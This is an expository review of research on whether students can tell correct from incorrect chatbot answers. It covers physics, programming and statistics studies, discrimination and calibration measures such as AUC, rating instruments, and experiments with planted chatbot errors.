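# Can students judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct? Answer length, style and the limits of student ratings

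## What it means to judge an answer, and how student ratings are collected

Educational chatbots are programs that answer students' questions, explain course material and comment on homework. Nearly all of them now run on large language models, which produce text piece by piece from patterns in their training data. Most of their answers are correct, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly. Universities, companies and researchers collect student ratings to decide whether a chatbot is good enough to keep, which of two chatbots is better and what to change. A student rating is any score, thumbs-up or choice between answers. How far these decisions can rely on ratings depends largely on whether students can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

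In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023), 102 first- and second-year physics students rated four explanations of why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs the water. (Friction slows the water near the bottom, and the slower layer drifts inward.) The researchers told the students that ChatGPT had written all four, but they had written the correct one themselves. The other three came from the January 2023 release of ChatGPT, and all were flawed. Most of the students did not know the topic, and on average they rated one of the flawed explanations as highly as the correct one. On two easier questions, closer to what the course had covered, they rated the correct solution best. The study is evidence about how well students judge answers, but not about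 how often chatbots are wrong today, since current models would very probably explain the scraps correctly.

### Four things a rating may express

A high mark can mean that the student believes the answer is correct, that she found it clear, that it helped her with the task, or that she liked it. Only the first of these, perceived correctness, can be compared with actual correctness, which experts or an answer key establish. If a student gives a wrong answer a high mark because it is clear, the mark does not show that she misjudged its accuracy.

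Dahlkemper and colleagues had students rate each explanation from "very low" to "very high" on factual correctness, completeness, comprehensibility, quality of language and suitability as a sample solution. The ratings for language hardly differed between ChatGPT's explanations and the researchers' own, but the ratings for accuracy differed. Students can evidently distinguish accuracy from quality of language when they rate each one, which a single thumbs-up does not allow.

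Students can find a correct answer unhelpful, or a partly incorrect one helpful. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) offered hints from GPT-4 to students in an online data science course, who marked each hint Helpful or Unhelpful. Two experienced teachers later judged the same hints by a rubric that required a good hint to be correct, informative and comprehensible, and to leave some of the work to the student. Students and teachers agreed on 91 of 139 hints. Students found 37 hints unhelpful that the teachers rated as high-quality. In ten of those cases the student seems to have wanted more detail than the hint was meant to give, and in eight the hint missed what the student was stuck on. Students also found 11 hints helpful that the teachers rated as low-quality. Most of these were partly incorrect,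 and the researchers suspect that students used the correct part to fix their program. It would be unfair to call either set of ratings mistaken, because a student who marks a correct hint Unhelpful may be accurately reporting that they are still stuck.

It is harder to isolate how much students like an answer. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), which compares Google's model with its rivals, educators playing the role of students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for supporting learning goals. When they judged as educators again, they clearly preferred Gemini. The researchers attribute the shift to a tension between what students find immediately helpful and what is sound teaching. This evidence is indirect, because the educators were only imagining how students would judge.

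### The novice's difficulty

Students know best whether an answer was clear to them, helped them or pleased them, but checking whether it is correct often takes the knowledge they were trying to acquire. A student who could see that an explanation of the paper scraps leaves out friction at the bottom of the glass would hardly need the explanation. Among the physics students, the gap between the marks for the correct solution and those for ChatGPT's answers was wider for students who thought they knew the topic better.

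*Generative AI as a lab partner* (Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger, 2024) describes students having difficulty judging a chatbot's answers in a school laboratory. In March 2024, the researchers gave 19 Swedish high school students access to GPT-3.5 during an experiment in which sound waves hold a small particle in the air. One group asked for a simple explanation and was satisfied with a reply that described an invisible basket and compared the effect to keeping a ball up by blowing on it from below. The comparison fits the experiment badly, because the apparatus had two speakers facing each other and the particle floated only when the speakers were certain distances apart. A group that had studied more physics received two formulas for the speed of sound, one giving about 2,000 metres per second and the other 344. They chose the second because it seemed more reasonable, which they could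 judge because they already had a rough idea of the answer. The first formula had the right form but a constant in the wrong units.

Some errors take less knowledge to spot than others. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), researchers examining automated feedback on statistics exams expected most students to quickly notice the mistake when the feedback rejected "0.30€" because the expected answer was "30 cents". They worried more about convincingly worded explanations that confuse one statistical concept with another, which a student may absorb without suspecting an error.

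Students who know little about a subject may also not realize that they need to check an answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, deliberately put errors into a statistics chatbot. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), some learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work if those beliefs are limited or wrong. On average, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error.

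*From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) describes a lecture chatbot built on GPT-4o. Users in the main study rated their trust in the accuracy of its answers at 4.2 out of 5, and none pointed out an error in the chat. Because the material was mostly new to these users, the researchers did not rely on their reports and had two machine learning experts check the answers. The experts found 97.6% of the answers factually correct. The users' trust was well placed, but it took the experts to establish that, and users might have rated a worse chatbot about as highly.

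### Ways of checking, and what they cost

A student who cannot judge an answer directly can still test it indirectly. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) lists the methods students describe: reworking the problem, consulting course materials, comparing with classmates, running the question through another model, searching the web and asking the chatbot to check itself.

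The textbook or lecture slides are probably the safest sources for checking an answer, since they match what the course teaches. Using them takes time, and the student has to find the right passage and recognise that it is relevant. A web search covers more material but involves more reading, much of it on sites whose quality the student must also judge. One participant in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) preferred to return to the chat because "reading everything seems too much".

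A second source can be a classmate or another chatbot. One student in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) counted agreement between AI tools' answers as a check. This is quick, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Checking for internal consistency is even easier, because the student only has to ask the same question in a fresh chat and see whether the answer changes, as one of the stronger groups in the Swedish laboratory did. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 computer engineering students, one of whom reasoned that a changing answer usually means the model is guessing. The method misses any error that the model repeats every time. Challenging the chatbot within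 the same conversation is riskier, since some of the surveyed students had seen a model accept a user's wrong solution.

Testing a result is the strongest check where the task allows it. A student can run the code, put a number into the formula or see whether the units match, and the outcome does not depend on how persuasive the explanation was. But many tasks offer nothing to run. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed 211 undergraduates through seven assignments in autumn 2025. Of those who used a language model, 87.8% said they tested its output on an algorithms homework and 27.5% on a report about usability, where web search was more common. A passed test shows only that the code works on the cases tried, and the explanation beside it may still be wrong.

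It is uncertain how often students make these checks. In every assignment that Nizamani and colleagues studied, at least nine in ten users reported some form of checking, but these were self-reports from a course that taught students to check. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a diary study, ChatGPT users checked the accuracy of what they had found only seven times in 98 entries. The two studies differ in task, setting and method, so their results do not contradict each other, but the diaries are a reason to be cautious about what students say they usually do.

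### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 75 are correct. Anna accepts all 75 correct answers and 15 of the 25 incorrect ones, so she believes that 90 are correct. Ben believes that 75 are correct, which is the right number, but he accepts all 25 incorrect answers and only 50 of the correct ones.

| | Correct answers accepted (of 75) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 25) | Calibration gap | AUC |
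|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75 | 15 | 15 points | 0.70 |
| Ben | 50 | 25 | 0 points | 0.33 |

The calibration gap is the difference between how often people think answers are correct and how often they are. Anna overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Ben has no gap, but every answer he rejects is correct. Only two in three of the answers he accepts are correct, compared with three in four of all the chatbot's answers, so accepting every answer would be more reliable than following his judgments.

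Ben lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

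In the example there are 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. Anna puts the correct answer above the incorrect one in 75 × 10 = 750 pairs and accepts both in the other 1,125. A tie conventionally counts as half, so her AUC is (750 + 562.5) / 1,875 = 0.70. Ben ties 1,250 pairs and puts the incorrect answer above the correct one in the other 625, so his AUC is (0 + 625) / 1,875 = 0.33.

The AUC depends only on how a student's ratings order the answers. A student who gave every correct answer five points and every incorrect answer four would score a perfect 1, even though she seems to trust every answer.

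A gap of zero can also conceal errors that cancel out, and Ben's does. Expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues use, avoids this. It sorts judgments into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If accepting an answer counts as 100% confidence and rejecting it as 0%, Anna's error is 0.15 and Ben's is 0.50. (Steyvers and colleagues use the phrase "calibration gap" for something else, the distance between people's confidence and the model's internal confidence.)

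In their experiments, adults without specialist knowledge used the models' ordinary explanations to judge answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The participants were not students in a course, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models often got wrong. Both measures require someone to establish which answers were correct, so neither can be calculated from an average rating alone.

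### The instruments and the decisions they inform

The simplest way to collect ratings is a button under each answer. It takes a second to press and ties the rating to a particular answer, but it records no reason and reaches only students who use the system. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) reports over 700 one-click ratings of usefulness and acknowledges that students who rarely used the chatbot were under-represented. The wording of the question matters as much as the format. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a GPT-4o homework tutor for circuit analysis, reports 66 responses to a question about whether the feedback was useful. Of these, 90.9% were positive and one reported errors. These figures don't show how many students received a wrong correction and still found the feedback useful overall.

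Five-point scales record degree, but it is easy to read more into a rating than the question asked. A course assistant called Ask ME received average ratings between 4.57 and 4.77 for the quality of its responses. In *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025), the assistant's developers took these high ratings as a sign that the responses were accurate, although the question was about quality rather than correctness.

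In a paired choice, the rater sees two answers, or talks to two systems, and picks the better one. This avoids the problem of students using a rating scale differently, so that one student's four is another's five. For the Gemini comparison, 189 educators contributed 1,333 such match-ups, and the researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. The model assigns each system a strength *s* and sets the probability that raters prefer A to B at *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>), so a system twice as strong as its rival should win two times in three. The ranking is relative, so one answer wins even if both are wrong.

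End-of-course surveys cover a whole term and rely on memory, but they let students give reasons. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 1,157 students gave informative answers about what they disliked in their AI learning aids or would improve. Students wanted clearer and deeper explanations in 19.9% of these answers and better accuracy in 10.5%. The accuracy figure reflects only errors that students noticed or feared.

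Developers use all these results to revise their systems, as the lecture chatbot's team did after a pilot. Companies use them to rank models and, in some cases, to train new ones, and researchers use them as evidence that a system works. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten recent computational linguistics papers that tested educational systems with real students, and found that nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning gains. Such self-reports may be enough to choose a page layout or the tone of a hint, but judging whether a chatbot is accurate enough for beginners also requires checking its answers against an answer key.

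## Studies in which students rate answers that experts have checked

The most direct way to test whether students can judge a chatbot's answers is to have them rate answers that experts have also checked. Several research groups have done this in physics and programming, mostly with a few dozen students or fewer and with models that companies have since replaced.

In February 2023, Dahlkemper and colleagues gave physics students at the University of Göttingen three questions. The easiest asked which of two cylinders, one solid and one hollow, reaches the bottom of a slope first if both have the same mass and outer radius. The middle one was about waves, and the hardest was about paper scraps in a glass of water. Each question came with three flawed answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers' own solution, in random order. The analysis included 97 of the 102 students.

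The solid cylinder wins because its mass lies closer to the axis, so less of its energy goes into spinning and more into moving forward. One of ChatGPT's answers named the hollow cylinder. Another named the solid one but said it wins because it resists spinning more, when in fact it resists spinning less. A student who knew only which cylinder wins could have caught the first error but not the second.

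The researchers had collected five ChatGPT answers to each question and asked physicists and more advanced students to rate them in a pilot. For each question, they kept the best-rated answer, the worst-rated one and a third for variety. The physicists rated the researchers' own solutions highest on every criterion but had some objections. After one expert called the cylinder solution unsuitable, the researchers added a missing condition to it. A pilot participant later pointed out that the paper-scraps solution used the term "centrifugal force" loosely.

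### Familiar and unfamiliar physics

The researchers combined the students' marks on the five criteria into two scores. Marks for factual correctness, completeness and suitability as a sample solution tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into a score for scientific accuracy. Comprehensibility and quality of language made up the score for linguistic quality. The accuracy score therefore covers somewhat more than perceived correctness, since a true but incomplete answer can lose marks.

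On the cylinder question, students rated the correct solution 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.07 for language. The averages over all four answers were 2.59 and 3.69, so the three flawed answers averaged about 2.1 for accuracy and 3.6 for language. Students rated the flawed answers almost two points lower than the correct one for accuracy, but only half a point lower for language. Results on the wave question were similar. The students, mostly in their first semester, distinguished the correct solution from the flawed answers well on material from their own course.

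On the question about paper scraps, students rated one flawed answer almost as highly as the solution. According to that answer, stirring creates a current that pushes the scraps upwards, they sink again because they are heavier than water, and a "natural balancing of the currents" leaves them in the middle. The researchers suspect that it did well because it contained no wrong statements and seemed to answer the question. A reader new to the topic is unlikely to notice that it left out friction.

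In the abstract of both the preprint and the journal version, the researchers write that students rated the flawed answer "just as good" as the solution. In the preprint's results section, however, students rated the solution significantly higher for accuracy (t = 2.82, p = 0.01), but not significantly higher for language (t = 1.09, p = 0.28). The test is the better guide, so the abstract slightly overstates the students' failure. With 93 students, a t of 2.82 is a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is small. If the differences followed a normal distribution, roughly four students in ten rated the flawed answer at least as highly as the correct one.

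The good results are harder to interpret because the only correct answer to each question was also the only one that physicists had written. Students who recognised how physicists write explanations could have preferred it without following the physics. That seems unlikely to explain all of the two-point gap on the cylinders, but it could explain part of it.

### What knowledge changes

Before reading the answers, each student estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam. Dahlkemper and colleagues compared these estimates with the gap between the student's accuracy mark for the solution and their average mark for the three flawed answers. On the two easier questions, students who expected higher scores tended to show wider gaps. The estimates accounted for about 14% of the variation in the gap on the cylinders question and 11% on the waves question.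 On the paper scraps question, the estimates were unrelated to the gap.

Knowledge may still help on hard topics. The physicists in the pilot distinguished the solution from the flawed answers more sharply than the students did. Most of the students did not know this topic, so the study had little chance to detect an effect of knowledge, and their estimates of their own scores may have been close to guesses. The researchers also caution that self-assessment is a distant substitute for a test of knowledge. A test might have shown a stronger relationship.

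Experts gave a chatbot's answers lower average ratings than students did in a study by Ratuszniak, Gos and colleagues (2025), *Performance of ChatGPT in Pediatric Audiology as Rated by Students and Experts*. Twenty third-year students and 16 professionals in hearing medicine rated GPT-3.5's answers to 20 questions about hearing problems in children. For correctness, the students' average was 4.00 out of 5 and the experts' was 3.69, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). For completeness, the averages were 3.88 and 3.48, a significant difference. The experts may have noticed omissions that the students missed, or the students may simply have been more generous. We cannot tell which from the averages, because the researchers did not sort the answers into correct and incorrect ones.

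The ratings for one question in the same study are more informative. The researchers asked ChatGPT what the yellow and blue certificates mean in Poland's hearing screening for children. It gave an explanation when asked in Polish, but replied that it had no specific information when asked in English. Students and experts together rated the Polish answer 4.69 for correctness and the English one 1.64, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The students recognised the poor answer as well as the experts did, but no training in audiology is needed to see that a reply doesn't answer the question.

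Specialists can also give higher ratings than non-specialists. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers by humans and by ChatGPT-4 at 4.44 for accuracy, while clinicians from outside the specialty rated them at 3.96. If the answers were good, the specialists were right to mark them higher. The physicists in Göttingen gave ChatGPT's flawed answers lower marks than the students did, and tended to give the correct solutions higher ones. The gap between a rater's marks for correct and incorrect answers is therefore a better sign of knowledge than a low average mark.

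### Language ratings and accuracy ratings

Students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its accuracy highly. In the Göttingen data, the two scores correlated at .45 for the cylinders, .60 for the waves and .47 for the paper scraps, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The researchers then asked how much of the difference in accuracy marks between the four answers would remain if their language marks had been equal. They measured the difference with η², the share of the variation in accuracy marks associated with which answer the student read.

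| Question | η² without correction | η² after controlling for language marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | .53 | .46 |
| Waves | .49 | .26 |
| Paper scraps | .57 | .43 |

On the wave question, nearly half of the effect disappeared. Dahlkemper and colleagues take this as a sign that students' impression of how well an answer is written influences their judgment of its accuracy. They may be right, but the figures would look much the same if students' judgment of accuracy influenced their impression of the writing. Students who have decided that an answer is correct may rate its wording more highly, and those who have spotted a contradiction may well call the answer hard to understand, which would lower the language score because comprehensibility was half of it.

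The correlations are also ambiguous because the researchers pooled the ratings of all four answers. The correct solution got high marks for both accuracy and comprehensibility, which raises the correlation even if no student confused the two. If a correct explanation is easier to follow because its steps fit together, then correcting the accuracy marks for comprehensibility also removes some of the evidence that students can tell it is correct.

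To show that better wording makes students more likely to believe an answer, researchers would have to give different students the same content worded well or badly, as experiments on tone and fluency do. The Göttingen figures do show that students' judgments of language and accuracy overlap but are not the same. Even after the correction, a quarter to nearly half of the variation in accuracy marks was associated with the answer itself.

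### Feedback on a student's own solution

*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of secondary school students who had registered for the German Physics Olympiad and were practising for it voluntarily. These students were solving the problems themselves, unlike the Göttingen students, who rated answers to questions they were not trying to solve. Each student typed in a solution, received feedback from GPT-4o, revised the solution and received feedback again. The researchers had given the model a list of the concepts, formulas and steps that a good solution to each problem should contain, hoping this would reduce errors.

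After each problem, students could rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the feedback "appeared to be factually correct". The average over 64 ratings from 38 students was 4.4. One of the researchers and an assistant then checked the feedback independently, agreed on a verdict, and found errors in 13 of the 64 cases, or about 20%. Some were calculation slips, others were wrong formulas or concepts, and in some cases the model rejected a correct solution because its method was unusual.

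Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. One gave the feedback the lowest possible mark because it had rejected a correct solution based on the direction of the axes. This student had already worked out the answer, and so had an unusually good basis for judging the feedback. Comments were optional, so students may have noticed other errors without writing about them.

Comparing the ratings themselves is a better test. Because some students had rated several problems, the researchers compared ratings only for the problem that most students had attempted. The 27 students who received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average, and the 9 who received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The difference was not significant in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by the order of their ratings (U = 148.5, p = 0.28).

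Dividing the U statistic by the number of pairs gives the AUC. With 27 × 9 = 243 pairs, the AUC is 148.5 / 243, or about 0.61.

This is only a little better than chance, but the estimate is very uncertain. With 9 ratings in the smaller group, the plausible range runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so the students may have been unable to tell correct feedback from incorrect, or quite good at it. The AUC would have had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The researchers would have needed around 280 ratings, about 70 of them on incorrect feedback, for an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 0.61. Maus and colleagues warn that the test may have missed a real effect. Their result is consistent with students overlooking errors, but it can't establish that they do.

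Student ratings are easy to misread when experts haven't checked the answers. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback*, used GPT-4o to comment on written arguments in a large introductory physics course. Most students who answered the survey called the feedback mostly accurate, and their ratings did not differ significantly between those who had solved the underlying problem correctly and those who had not. The researchers call this extremely promising, which it would be if the feedback was accurate for both groups. But students who misunderstood the problem might also rate inaccurate feedback highly, and the researchers left the comparison with a human grader for later work.

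*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on statistics teaching, summarizes earlier research in which students praised the clarity and tone of automated feedback, while experts found problems with its correctness. Some of the students also called the feedback incomplete or unhelpful and preferred comments from people. The students' and experts' judgments mostly come from different studies and concern different feedback, so they don't show that any particular student missed an error.

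Students' general trust in a chatbot is even weaker evidence of whether they can judge particular answers. Ding et al. (2023), in *Students' perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class*, found that most students trusted ChatGPT to answer physics questions correctly despite its inaccuracy. A student who generally trusts ChatGPT can still reject a bad answer.

### Programs and the comments on them

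Programming is useful for these studies because researchers can often check whether an answer is correct by running the code. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students read GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on two faulty programs for each of two exercises. For each exercise, the feedback was correct for one program and wrong for the other. The students said whether the feedback pointed to real problems in the code.

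On the first exercise, all 11 students accepted the correct feedback, which concerned a very simple program with a single fault, and only 3 of 9 accepted the wrong feedback. On the second exercise, 5 of 10 accepted the correct feedback and 6 of 10 accepted the wrong feedback. Students who accepted the wrong feedback also found it useful, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on the first exercise and 3.7 on the second.

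Many of the students who judged correctly had run the code and followed what the feedback claimed. Others relied on their impression of the feedback. Some thought wrong feedback seemed "perfect", while others distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code. Students who reject feedback for such reasons are sometimes right, but they have not found an error, and a confusing explanation can be correct.

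*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a larger study. Its 86 participants were Python programmers of mixed experience, so the results do not apply directly to students. Participants saw a short function and an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the assertion to describe the function's result, and participants judged whether it did.

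In one example, the function returns the elements that two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion works for many inputs but raises a false alarm if a shared element occurs twice in the first list. To notice this, a programmer has to think of an input not mentioned in the written description. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten developers to think aloud, many instead compared the parts of the assertion with the description one by one.

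Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They did perceive some differences in quality, since they rated the correct assertions as more complete descriptions of what the function does. Explanations in plain English did not help overall.

For yes-or-no judgments, the AUC is the average of the share of correct answers that people accept and the share of incorrect answers that they reject. This allows the programming results to be compared.

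| | Accepted when correct | Accepted when incorrect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, first exercise | 11 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 0.83 |
| The same study, second exercise | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.45 |
| Kaufman and Murali | 74% | 51% | 0.62 |

The value for the larger study is close to the 0.61 from the Physics Olympiad and to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues measured in adults without specialist knowledge. The tasks and people differ too much to treat this similarity as evidence of a constant in human judgment. Values for the two exercises were as far apart as 0.83 and 0.45, although both used the same kind of feedback from the same model. With about ten students in each cell, much of that difference could be chance, but it matches the Göttingen results, where students judged well on some questions and poorly on another.

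Beginners may have more trouble than these programmers. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that students in a first programming course struggle to find errors in code written by a language model. Yet some tools for beginners rely on the user to spot such errors quickly.

### How students check an answer that is right

In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) looked at the reasons behind students' marks, which the marks alone don't show. Twenty future physics teachers first wrote down three features they would examine in a classmate's solution. They then worked in small groups for about 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field near a charged rod, which requires setting up an integral. Only 8 of the 20 solved it fully or in part.

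Each student then gave the same problem to a chatbot and read its solution once. Seventeen used ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers checked all 20 solutions and found them correct. None of the students accepted the solution outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two points, and four did not accept it.

| | Accepted | Leaned towards accepting, with checks | Did not accept |
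|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem fully or in part (8) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Did not reach a consistent result (12) | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The two groups made much the same decisions for different reasons. Students who had made progress on the problem checked signs, units and assumptions, or compared the solution with their own work. One of them held back because the chatbot had used vectors and the class had not. Most of those who had not reached a result could not follow the integration. One said of the steps, "I do not know whether they are correct". This student had good reason to be cautious but no way to resolve the doubt. From the decisions alone, the researchers could not have distinguished this student from one who was checking the signs.

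Because every solution was correct, the study can't show whether these students would catch an error. A student who is reluctant to accept any answer would have made the same choice. But the result is evidence against the idea that students accept whatever a chatbot produces, at least after they have listed their criteria and struggled with the problem themselves. Suárez and González add that students might accept a simpler solution more readily.

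In early 2023, Dahlkemper and colleagues got flawed answers to introductory questions without trying to. If current models rarely make such mistakes, as the 20 correct solutions suggest, researchers may have to collect many answers to find a few wrong ones, or plant the errors themselves. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot than the claim that a hollow cylinder wins the race, so the good results from 2023 could overstate how well students would judge the mistakes they meet today.

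### Rating an answer and working with one

Asking students to rate accuracy alerts them that answers may be wrong. The Göttingen survey began with questions about artificial intelligence, including whether its answers are always correct, and most students strongly agreed that they can contain errors. Three of every four answers they then read were flawed. They also saw several answers to the same question, so when one named the solid cylinder and another the hollow one, they could tell that at least one was wrong. A student who asks a chatbot for help usually gets a single answer and no such warning.

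Other conditions probably made the students less careful than they would be when studying. They had instructions to judge each solution by their first impression, without solving the problem. First-semester students took 14 minutes on average for the whole survey, which leaves about a minute for each of the 12 answers. No grade depended on the result. A student with an assignment to hand in has more reason to check, but also more reason to finish quickly. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) found that physics students who used ChatGPT to solve problems showed limited reflection.

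The Physics Olympiad study comes closer to ordinary use, because the students were working on their own solutions and rated the feedback only afterwards. In their ratings, they distinguished correct from incorrect feedback much less clearly than the Göttingen students did on the two easier questions. Lower alertness might explain this, but so might harder problems, subtler errors or the small sample. To isolate the effect of alertness, researchers would have to give the same answers to two randomly assigned groups, ask one to rate them and the other to work with them, and record how each group handles the wrong answers.

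## Experiments that test whether students notice and reject wrong answers

Researchers can plant wrong answers to see what students do with them while studying. Because the researchers know which answers are wrong, they can record whether a learner reports the error, copies it or works around it. Li and colleagues did this with a chatbot for introductory statistics. Their learners had instructions to report problems, a reward for doing so and other sources to check against, so the conditions for catching errors were better than in most private study.

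The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems on a site similar to an online course platform, and could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics the participants were learning. Participants could report a problem with any response by clicking a button below it, and reporting could earn them a small bonus.

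Despite this help, learners had an average chance of only about 15% of reporting an error, and those who encountered errors solved 25 to 30% of the practice problems correctly, according to Stevens News. Learners whose chatbot made no errors solved 60 to 66% of the same problems. Missed errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy).

The physics students in Göttingen, most of whom also knew that answers might be wrong, did much better on their two easier questions. But they were comparing four answers about material close to their own course, while Li's learners were using one chatbot for a subject they were only beginning to learn. Telling learners to look for errors evidently does little if they see no reason to open the textbook.

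### Why learners did not check

Some participants checked only the answers that conflicted with their own beliefs, which can fail when those beliefs are wrong. A learner who wrongly thinks that a large standard deviation means that values lie close together would notice no conflict with a chatbot that made the same mistake, and might start to doubt one that got it right. Other participants, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Tiffany Li, the study's first author, told Stevens News that chatbots' eloquent and confident wording encourages such trust. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

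Students can also have trouble spotting errors in feedback on their own work. *Beyond Correctness* cites earlier research in which students found these errors harder to detect when the feedback called a wrong answer correct. A student who reads that her wrong solution is right will probably go on to the next problem, whereas one who reads that her solution is wrong has a reason to recheck it and may discover that the feedback is mistaken, as one Physics Olympiad student did in the study by Maus and colleagues.

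### How far the comparison can be trusted

Li and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-experimental, which means that students were not assigned to the chatbot with errors fully at random. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average at the start. Without it, one group may know more statistics or be more motivated. The researchers analysed their data with Bayesian causal inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for an effect and narrows it as the data come in. This method can adjust for differences between the groups that the researchers measured, but not for differences they didn't measure.

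Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole result. The two groups' scores were at least 30 percentage points apart, so the learners who saw errors would have had to be far weaker to begin with to account for this gap. The 15% figure does not depend on the comparison, because it describes only learners who saw errors.

### Reporting an error and noticing it

A learner may notice an error but not report it because she is unsure or suspects that she has misunderstood the topic. The reporting rate is therefore the minimum share of errors that learners noticed.

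In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured whether people noticed planted errors separately from whether they reported them. They recruited 180 adults, not specifically students, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The tasks were everyday decisions such as renting an apartment, so the results show how people handle planted errors in general and bear only indirectly on learning.

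Each participant read three recommendations from an AI assistant, two of which broke a requirement listed on the same screen. One proposed waiting two weeks for a door lock that had to be in place within a week. Participants could accept a recommendation unchanged or select passages and write what they wanted the assistant to change. At the end, the researchers explained the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them.

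When participants said they had noticed an error, they had named it in their written request 72% of the time. When they did not say so, they had named it 4% of the time or less. Participants who had only suspected a problem accepted the faulty passage almost as often (90%) as those who had noticed nothing (92%). The 72% may be too low, because people who have just read an explanation of an error can easily convince themselves that they had seen it.

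Li's learners reported 15% of the errors. If they had also reported 72% of the errors they noticed, they would have noticed about 21% of all errors. The two tasks are too different for this to be a real estimate, but at that rate learners would still have missed most errors. The low practice scores also suggest that most learners had not noticed the errors without reporting them, although a learner can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

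Whether people notice an error also depends on what kind it is. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared broken requirements with factual errors, which participants could find only by consulting the supporting sources. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people were likely to catch them. Li and colleagues planted factual errors, which makes their participants' low reporting rate less surprising.

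### Mathematics feedback with different amounts of error

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, varied how often the feedback was wrong. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on twelve mathematics problems in an online tutoring system. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, a second received errors in half of the feedback, a third received errors in all of it, and the fourth received no feedback.

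In a preregistered randomized experiment, learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. This is good evidence that ratings can reflect errors, but it shows only that average ratings differ between feedback with few errors and feedback with many. It doesn't show whether learners whose feedback was half wrong could tell which messages were wrong.

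The results for perceived usefulness are less clear because the study's extended abstract contradicts itself. One sentence reports that learners found the feedback more useful when all of it was wrong, but a later one reports that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The later sentence is more likely to be right, because it fits the accuracy ratings and the researchers use it to contrast learners' opinions of the feedback with how much they learned.

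Learners who received only accurate feedback and learners who received only wrong feedback both improved significantly from the first test to the second, and both gained significantly more than the group without feedback. Those who received only wrong feedback were more confused than the group without feedback and spent longer on the tasks. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners detected the errors and thought harder about the problems as a result.

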